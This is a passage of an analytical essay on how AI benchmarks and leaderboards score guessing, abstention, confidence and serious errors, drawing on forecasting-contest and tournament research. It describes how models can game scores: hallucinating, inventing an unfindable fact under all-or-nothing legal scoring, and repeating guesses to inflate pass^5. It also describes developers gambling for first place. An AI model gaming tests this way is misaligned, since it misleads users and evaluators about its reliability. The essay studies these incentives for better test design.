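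Penalties may also be unfair to cautious students, who may leave a question blank when bolder students with the same knowledge would answer it. Studies disagree about whether this puts women at a disadvantage. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* describes eight years of medical exams with the options true, false and abstain, in which men did much better than women. It also cites a study in which men had an advantage on SAT questions when wrong answers carried no penalty, but the difference was no longer significant when students also had to rate their confidence.

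Students probably leave some questions blank even when they have partial knowledge of the answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared ordinary penalties for wrong answers with a format in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. The share of students who left at least one question blank was 28.3% lower on average with the elimination format.

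Differences in willingness to guess are less of a fairness problem for AI models than for human test-takers, since developers can change that willingness through training. But a model that abstains can also withhold partial knowledge that would have helped the user.

### Telling the model the rule

Students usually know how an exam is scored, but most AI tests don't give the model their scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that state how the test scores correct answers, errors and abstentions. In February 2026, they tested whether open rubrics would make a developer more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations.

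The method was the consistency check mentioned earlier. A model answers the question twice, gives its first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The researchers tested this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a rubric and then with a sentence stating the credit for abstaining. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

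| Model | No rubric, *L* = 0 | No rubric, *L* = 1 | Rubric stated, *L* = 0 | Rubric stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

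Under ordinary accuracy scoring, with no rubric and no penalty, the check lowered all four scores. With a stated rubric, the check raised all four at every penalty the researchers tried (0, 1, 3 and 9), so a developer that chose methods by score would adopt it.

However, the penalty seems to matter more than the rubric. With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores even when the prompt didn't mention scoring. With a stated rubric and no penalty, abstaining would be pointless, so a different check had the model pick the better of its two answers. The resulting gains of one or two points show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence about abstention.

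Stating the rule helped models that weren't using the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In nearly every case, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right.

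Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use. They also note that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

### Scoring stated confidence

A test can also require an answer to every question and ask how likely it is to be right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected Brier score is

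$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model's stated probability affects only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting a true belief gives the best expected score. If a model's confidence is 60%, its expected score is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.33 for reporting 90%.

The Brier score can't rank models by itself, because a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0% and get a perfect score. Adding a point for each right answer solves this:

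$$y - (q-y)^2$$

Higher scores are now better. An honest model's expected score on each question is *p*², so it does best by giving its most likely answer, and the deliberately wrong answer scores zero.

This combined score also avoids having to pick one penalty. Suppose a tester uses the stated confidence to decide whether the model answers or abstains at every threshold from 0 to 1, and gives *t* points for abstaining each time. The average over all thresholds is

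$$\frac{1 + y - (q-y)^2}{2}$$

which ranks models in the same order as the combined score. Giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice, though, and a hospital might care only about those above 90%.

#### Calibration error

Humanity's Last Exam uses a different measure, calibration error, which compares how confident a model says it is with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025, every model on its leaderboard scored below 30% on accuracy, and most had a calibration error above 70%. Those models stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

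Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and at its maximum when they are all right.

Calibration error is also not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, although its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Its Brier score is 0.21. A model that assigns 100% confidence to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones also has zero calibration error, but its Brier score is a perfect 0.

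Artificial Analysis already asks models for their confidence on HLE-Diamond, so it could calculate Brier scores without changing any questions.

### Withholding credit for serious errors

An agent may change the wrong customer's record or invent a term in a contract. Some agent tests give the whole task a zero for a mistake like this.

AutomationBench-AA, which tests office work across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, has nearly 12,000 automatic checks. Some are objectives the agent must achieve. Others are guardrails, conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Breaking one guardrail reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that every model tested at launch in July broke some guardrails. Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6%.

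By November, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of objectives and scored 77.8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Its score was about 17% below its completion rate, compared with 33% for Claude Fable 5. The rule may have encouraged this improvement, but a more capable agent would probably make fewer such mistakes anyway.

How strongly the rule discourages risk depends on what the agent has to lose. Suppose an agent has completed a share *a* of the objectives, and one more action would complete a further share *b* but has a probability *v* of breaking a guardrail. The action raises the expected score if

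$$(1-v)(a+b) > a, \quad\text{or}\quad v < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

An agent that has completed 80% of the objectives should attempt the last 20% only if the risk is below 20%, while an agent that has completed nothing should take the action at almost any risk. Once an agent has broken one guardrail, breaking more doesn't lower its score any further.

#### Invented facts in legal work

Harvey LAB-AA, a test based on legal tasks from the AI company Harvey, has a similar rule for material hallucinations, which are false statements that would mislead a reader on an important point. Artificial Analysis explains that, in Harvey's studies, lawyers choosing between two otherwise thorough documents paid particular attention to hallucinations. One AI model lists possible false statements in each document, and an AI judge then confirms or dismisses them. The check covers claims about the case files but not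 citations to statutes or case law, so an invented precedent would not trigger a score of zero.

Work on a task also earns credit only if it meets all of the task's 44 to 90 criteria. The table shows four of the top ten entries on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* in December 2026.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
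| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria but ranked tenth, most likely because of its hallucinations.

Requiring a document to meet every criterion weakens the rule, however. Suppose an agent can't find one fact that a document needs. If it leaves the fact out, it scores zero. If it invents the fact, it scores zero when the check catches it but might otherwise pass, so inventing can't lower its score. With partial credit, an honest document that met 54 of 55 criteria would earn 0.98. Inventing the last fact would then raise the expected score only if the chance of being caught was below 2%.

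### One success or five

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers can count a task as solved if the agent succeeds on at least one of *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*, or only if it succeeds on all of them, called pass^*k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for one task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

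Two agents with the same average success rate can get very different results.

| Agent | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 6 tasks out of 10 and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The inconsistent agent ranks far ahead on pass@5 but far behind on pass^5. Pass@5 suits work where someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded, while pass^5 suits work where the user has to rely on whatever answer the agent gives.

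AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis benchmark with 80 questions, ranks models by pass^5, the share of questions a model answers correctly on all five attempts. In the first results, from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 both had an average success rate of 64%. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, with a pass^5 of 54%. Gemini answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once but ranked ninth because its pass^5 was only 41%.

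In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* had a different leader on each measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led on pass^5 with 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines, led on pass@1 with 71.3%, and the same company's Inkling 2 Mini led on pass@5 with 91.3%.

Pass^*k* makes lucky guesses less valuable but doesn't reward abstaining, since a wrong answer and no answer both count as failures. If a model guesses independently each time with a 20% chance of success, it has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being right five times in a row. But if it repeats its first guess, the chance is still 20%. A model could therefore raise its score by answering more consistently, without abstaining more often when it is likely to be wrong.

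### What these rules cost

Any rule that discourages guessing also suppresses some right answers. We can calculate how many from the open-rubric experiment, using the scores without a rubric.

| Model | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Penalty above which the check raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
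| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

The check was worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. It might not be worthwhile for someone brainstorming, who can easily discard a bad suggestion. The check also requires running the model three times per question.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. The penalty can also change which model ranks first. Suppose that on 100 questions, one model gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while another gets 50 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on the rest. The first model ranks higher if the penalty is below 0.8, and the second does if it is above 0.8. Developers would therefore have reason to lobby for penalties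 that suited their models. Publishing scores at several penalties would show the trade-off, but those scores would still have to be combined to produce a single ranking.

Few prominent rankings use these rules. Harvey LAB-AA and AA-AnalystAgent don't count toward the Intelligence Index, and AutomationBench-AA makes up only 5% of it. AA-Omniscience is the only test in the index that scores an abstention above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more specialized hallucination tests would help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They would rather add open rubrics to the main tests, which could keep their existing questions.

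Competition may discourage testing organizations from penalizing wrong answers. The SAT dropped its penalty while losing market share to a rival that had none, and a leaderboard that depends on developers' cooperation or business could face similar pressure. Even if every test adopted a well-chosen penalty, a developer rewarded only for finishing first could still prefer a gamble that lowers its expected score.

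## Ranking rules that make gambling unprofitable

A gamble that loses points on average can still help a developer that only wants first place. How much it helps depends on the size of the test and on how steeply the rewards rise with rank.

### A losing bet that can still win

Suppose a test deducts one point for each wrong answer, so the break-even probability is 50%. When a trailing developer's model guesses on questions it doesn't know, it is right 40% of the time. Each guess then loses 0.2 points on average, with a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The table compares two tests on which the model doesn't know the answers to a third of the questions. The leader's score is fixed at 10 percentage points above what the trailing model would get by abstaining on those questions.

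| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 3,000 |
| Guesses | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average change in score | −6.7 points | −6.7 points |
| Standard deviation | 10.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Guesses that must be right to overtake the leader | 7 | 651 |
| Chance of overtaking the leader | 5.5% | Practically zero |

On the short test, the developer has no chance of first place if its model abstains and about a 1 in 18 chance if it guesses. If the model were only one question behind, guessing would give it a 17% chance. On the long test, even a one-question lead would be safe, because the trailing model would need 501 correct guesses and could expect only 400, with a standard deviation of about 15. AA-Omniscience has thousands of questions, and its net score also deducts one point per error, so blind guessing has almost no chance of improving a model's rank.

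This protection depends on the guesses being independent. Suppose the 1,000 unknown questions fall into ten groups of 100, and the model gets either all or none of each group right. The developer is then making ten large bets instead of 1,000 small ones, and its chance of overtaking the leader is 5.5% again. If all 1,000 answers depend on a single uncertainty, the chance is 40%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of guesses raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 10.4 points. Covering many unrelated subjects therefore gives more protection than adding questions on the same ones.

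### Forecasting contests have the same problem

Forecasters face this choice whenever a contest pays only the winner. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty if forecasters are paid according to their scores. But *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than they believe.

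*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Ann believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob believes 90%. If both report honestly, Ann gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0225 points but quadruples her chance of winning.

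People do this in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle competition to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Adding more events to a contest does not always make honest reporting the best strategy. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, while the others know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster does better by reporting 30% and 70%, however many events there are. With honest reports, it beats the others only if the likelier outcome occurs in more than 70% of events, and hedging lowers that threshold to 60%.

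This incentive can be small, though. With 32 events, hedging raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning from about 99.92% to 99.999%, so a small penalty for hedging or concern for its reputation could keep it honest. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if both have a real chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's report. Close races between AI developers may meet those conditions better than lopsided ones.

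### Honesty by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every situation. Their solution is to award the prize by lottery, with better odds for better scores. If there are *n* forecasters and *S* is 1 minus the Brier score, forecaster *i* wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \text{average } S \text{ of the others}\right)$$

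The table shows Ann's chances in both kinds of contest when Bob reports 90%.

| Contest | Ann's report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall, by Ann's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Best score wins | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lottery | 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Lottery | 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating now lowers Ann's chance of winning. In the lottery, each extra point of score raises her chance by the same amount whether she is ahead or behind, so adding variance doesn't help her. The same rule would remove the incentive to make guesses that lose points on average on the 30-question test.

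The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. If the event's true probability is 80%, Ann's forecast is exactly right, yet she wins only 50.5% of the time. With ten forecasters and one event, nobody can have more than a 20% chance of winning.

Holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries helps, but only slowly as the number of events grows. Over 1,000 independent events like this one, Ann would beat Bob about 62% of the time. If both were honest and the prize went to whoever had the better total score, she would beat him more than 99.9% of the time.

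*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for how many events are enough to pick a forecaster close to the best. For a 95% chance of picking one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best out of 100, the formulas give about 1,500 events for an ordinary contest with honest entrants and about 444,000 for the lotteries. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper also proves that the number for the lotteries must grow at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters. Landgraf's contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

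#### Later improvements

Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses regularization, a method from machine learning, to limit how much a small change in one report can affect the choice of winner. Forecasters may still exaggerate slightly, but any large exaggeration lowers their chance of winning. The number of events needed grows only with log *n*, as in a contest where everyone is honest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the result to events that are related within blocks, such as the races in one election.

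This method also chooses the winner partly at random, which organizers seem to dislike. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has ever used either mechanism. Their alternative has no lottery and scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, such as the average of the most accurate 5%, instead of against the actual outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% loses little, because the best of the others probably said something similar.

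Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions. The new scores predicted performance on held-out questions better than ordinary scores did. The evidence that they encourage honest reporting is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting can be an equilibrium when a contest scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they did not prove it for the estimates that their mechanism uses. The 2023 data also can't show how forecasters would respond to the new scoring rule.

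The method could suit a leaderboard for AI forecasters. It fits factual tests less well, because each model's confidence applies to its own answer, so two models with different answers are predicting different events.

### What the prizes do

An organizer can also keep the ordinary ranking and change what each place is worth. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested this with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers on the numbers 0 to 50, with an average of no more than 9. A computer drew one number from each distribution, and the student with the highest number in the group won the top prize. Each group played 20 rounds. The researchers could see from the distributions how much risk each student chose, instead of inferring it from the results.

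| Prizes, from first place to last | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 370, 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 370, 370, 370, 10, 10, 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

In the four-player groups, students took more than twice as much risk when one winner took nearly all the prize money as when only the last place lost, even though the total prize money was the same. Most of the other differences between prize schemes were also significant. The effect is much larger than in the Copenhagen experiment by Andersson and colleagues, perhaps because participants there had to pay to take risks and these students did not.

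Players took more risk in larger contests only when the number of winners stayed the same. Going from two players to four, with one winner in each case, raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2. Going from one winner among two players to three among six made no significant difference, although the theory had predicted an increase. For a leaderboard, this suggests that the number of entrants matters less than the share that get a reward.

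All the students started level and taking risks never lowered their average score, so the experiment didn't test how people act when they are behind or when a bet lowers their average. It does show that people respond strongly to the prizes, at least when they can see exactly what each place pays.

#### Softening the blow for last place

Making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking. In an example from Fang and colleagues, an organizer offering prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves 0.75 from first place to last. Their model predicts more risk-taking, even though the prizes are now closer together. Risk-taking in the model depends on how much each prize exceeds the last-place prize. Raising the last-place prize reduces the penalty for finishing last and shrinks third place's advantage by a larger proportion than first place's.

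A leaderboard that leaves out poor results has a similar effect. If a failed model never appears, its developer loses the money spent on training it but no reputation. Showing every released model's result, even when it is worse than its predecessor's, would make failed gambles hurt the developer's reputation too, though this wouldn't work for models that the developer never releases.

### The case for rewarding only the winner

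Kim and colleagues found that winner-take-all prizes produce the most effort when competitors choose their risk as well as their effort. This is surprising because when competitors can't choose their risk, the same prizes produce the least effort if each improvement is harder to make than the one before.

The difference comes from how competitors make themselves unpredictable. In a winner-take-all contest, rivals can easily do slightly better than a competitor whose result is predictable. A competitor that can't take risks therefore has to vary its effort, working very hard some of the time and hardly at all the rest. This is wasteful when each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. If it can take risks, it can put in steady effort because the gamble makes its result unpredictable.

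Sharing the prizes might therefore make AI developers more cautious but also less productive. The size of this trade-off depends on developers' costs. Fang and colleagues analyzed a version of their model in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In that version, effort depends on how far the average prize exceeds the last-place prize, and not on how the prizes are divided. An organizer could therefore split a large first prize among several places and get the same effort with less risk-taking. The advantage of winner-take-all that Kim and colleagues found must then come from a different cost structure, such as one where getting started is expensive and later improvements are cheap. Nobody has measured which cost structure fits AI development.

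The best scheme also depends on whose performance matters. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2022) extended Seel and Strack's casino-style model to other ways of dividing prizes. They found that winner-take-all always maximizes the top player's expected result, because only the best of many gambles counts. If the gambles lose on average, more equal prizes improve the typical player's result. With ten players and fair gambles, the fifth-best result is highest when the top seven places receive equal prizes.

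Someone who always switches to the best available model might therefore prefer that developers compete for a single prize, while a company that has built its product on a mid-ranked model would prefer that developers share the rewards. The expected top score also doesn't account for the harm a failed gamble does to people outside the contest.

### Changing the leaderboard

An operator can try to make luck less valuable or small score differences less important, but most of these changes move the incentive to gamble to another place in the rankings.

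#### Repeated runs

Averaging scores over several runs of the test reduces the effect of luck. If the trailing model on the 30-question test makes fresh guesses in each of five runs, its chance of overtaking the leader falls from 5.5% to about 0.02%. But if it makes the same guesses every time, the chance stays at 5.5%, so a developer that wanted to gamble would make its model repeat its guesses.

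Repeated runs also don't discourage developers from gambling on the whole model. If an untried training method made a model truly 4 points better or worse, every run would include that difference. A leaderboard that removed it would no longer measure how good the models are, which is what its readers want to know.

#### Ties

Arena already shows the range of ranks that each model's confidence interval allows. A leaderboard could go further and give models the same rank when the difference between them is too small to be reliable.

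In the earlier two-developer example, the leader's standard deviation is 1. The trailing developer can either safely gain 1 point or raise its standard deviation from 1 to 4. The table shows the trailing developer's chance of finishing first, or tied for first, if the leaderboard treats a gap of up to 2 points as a tie.

| Rule | Expected gap | Change nothing | Safe gain of 1 point | Risky method |
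|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 1 | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| No ties | 3 | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| No ties | 5 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Ties within 2 points | 1 | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Ties within 2 points | 3 | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Ties within 2 points | 5 | 2% | 8% | 23% |

The tie rule makes the safe gain the better choice for a developer 3 points behind. But it also moves the boundary down by 2 points, so a developer 5 points behind now has exactly the odds that the one 3 points behind had before, and the same reason to gamble.

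Ties can also give the leader a reason to gamble. If sole first place is worth more than a shared one, a developer that is 1 point ahead needs to extend its lead beyond 2 points to avoid a tie. Its chance of doing so is 24% with a standard deviation of 1 and 40% with a standard deviation of 4.

If models tie when their confidence intervals overlap, a model with fewer votes has a wider interval and ties with more rivals, so its developer might prefer that it collect votes slowly. A fixed number of votes for every model would prevent this. These ties also don't always sort models into separate groups, because A can tie with B, and B with C, while A is clearly better than C.

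#### Tiers

Tiers put models into groups, such as the top three and the next four, without ranking them within each group. How much this helps depends on how many models the top tier includes. For example, one of ten equal developers might raise its standard deviation from 1 to 4.

| Reward goes to | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| First place only | 10% | 36% |
| Top three | 30% | 44% |
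| Top five | 50% | 50% |
| Top seven | 70% | 56% |

A top tier that includes more than half of the field therefore encourages equally matched developers to play it safe. Fang and colleagues describe a similar earlier result by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler. When competitors could choose any symmetric risk, they took the maximum if fewer than half would win and none if more than half would. Fang and colleagues' model also allows lopsided risks, and its competitors still take some risk when most of them win. They choose a high chance of a result slightly above average and a small chance of a very bad one.

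Real developers are not equal, and the one just below a tier has the most to gain from a gamble. Several tiers with small differences in reward are safer than one tier with a large reward, because moving up a tier is worth less. With enough tiers, the reward becomes nearly proportional to the score, and developers no longer gain from variance. A broad top tier is also less useful to readers, since a table that puts seven of ten models in the same group doesn't help them choose among those seven.

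#### Thresholds

A leaderboard could instead certify every model that scores above a fixed level, such as 90%. Developers would no longer have to beat one another, so one developer's gamble would not push the others to take more risk. A developer that falls short can keep improving its model until it passes, whereas the score needed for first place may rise as fast as the developer's own score.

Developers just below the threshold still have a reason to gamble. A developer that expects to score 3 points below it has a 0.1% chance of passing if the standard deviation of its score is 1 point, and a 23% chance if it is 4. A developer that expects to score 3 points above the threshold is better off avoiding risk.

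An early draft of the paper by Kim and colleagues considers a contest that pays the top competitor only if its result exceeds a minimum. In equilibrium, some results pile up at zero. A result just below the minimum earns no more than a complete failure, so competitors give up middling results to improve their chance of exceeding the minimum.

An operator can make lucky passes rarer by requiring a model to pass on three separate sets of questions. If the spread comes only from luck in each test, the 23% chance falls to about 1%. If it comes from a risky training method, the model will usually pass all three or none, so the requirement changes little.

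### Rewards that the operator doesn't set

In the experiments, the organizer paid the prizes. Most of what a developer gains from a high rank comes from customers, investors and the press, and a leaderboard's operator can only change the information those groups see.

Readers can ignore the uncertainty that a leaderboard reports. Arena publishes rank spreads, but a Japanese bank's note that reprinted its top 40 gave only ranks and names. If a table lists models as tied but still includes their scores, anyone can turn it back into a strict ranking. An operator could withhold the exact scores, but readers who want a winner could then turn to a rival leaderboard that names one.

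Splitting one leaderboard into several, for example for coding, law and cheap models, creates more first places without requiring anyone to ignore the scores. More developers can come first on a leaderboard, which should weaken the incentive to gamble on any one of them. But splitting also gives each developer more chances to come first by luck, especially if each leaderboard has fewer questions or votes.

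The operator's influence depends on why first place is valuable. Ties and tiers could reduce that value if it comes mainly from the table putting one name at the top and journalists repeating it. They would make little difference if customers would find out which model is best anyway and all switch to it. The OpenRouter traffic data suggest that customers spread their business across several developers near the top. If the wider market is similar, it already works somewhat like a broad top tier.

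Organizations that award the prize themselves have more control. A government agency or a large company that chooses its AI supplier from a ranking could divide the contract among the developers of all the models that meet its requirements. Developers whose models fall just short would still have a reason to gamble, but those whose models comfortably meet the requirements would not need to take risks to try to finish first.
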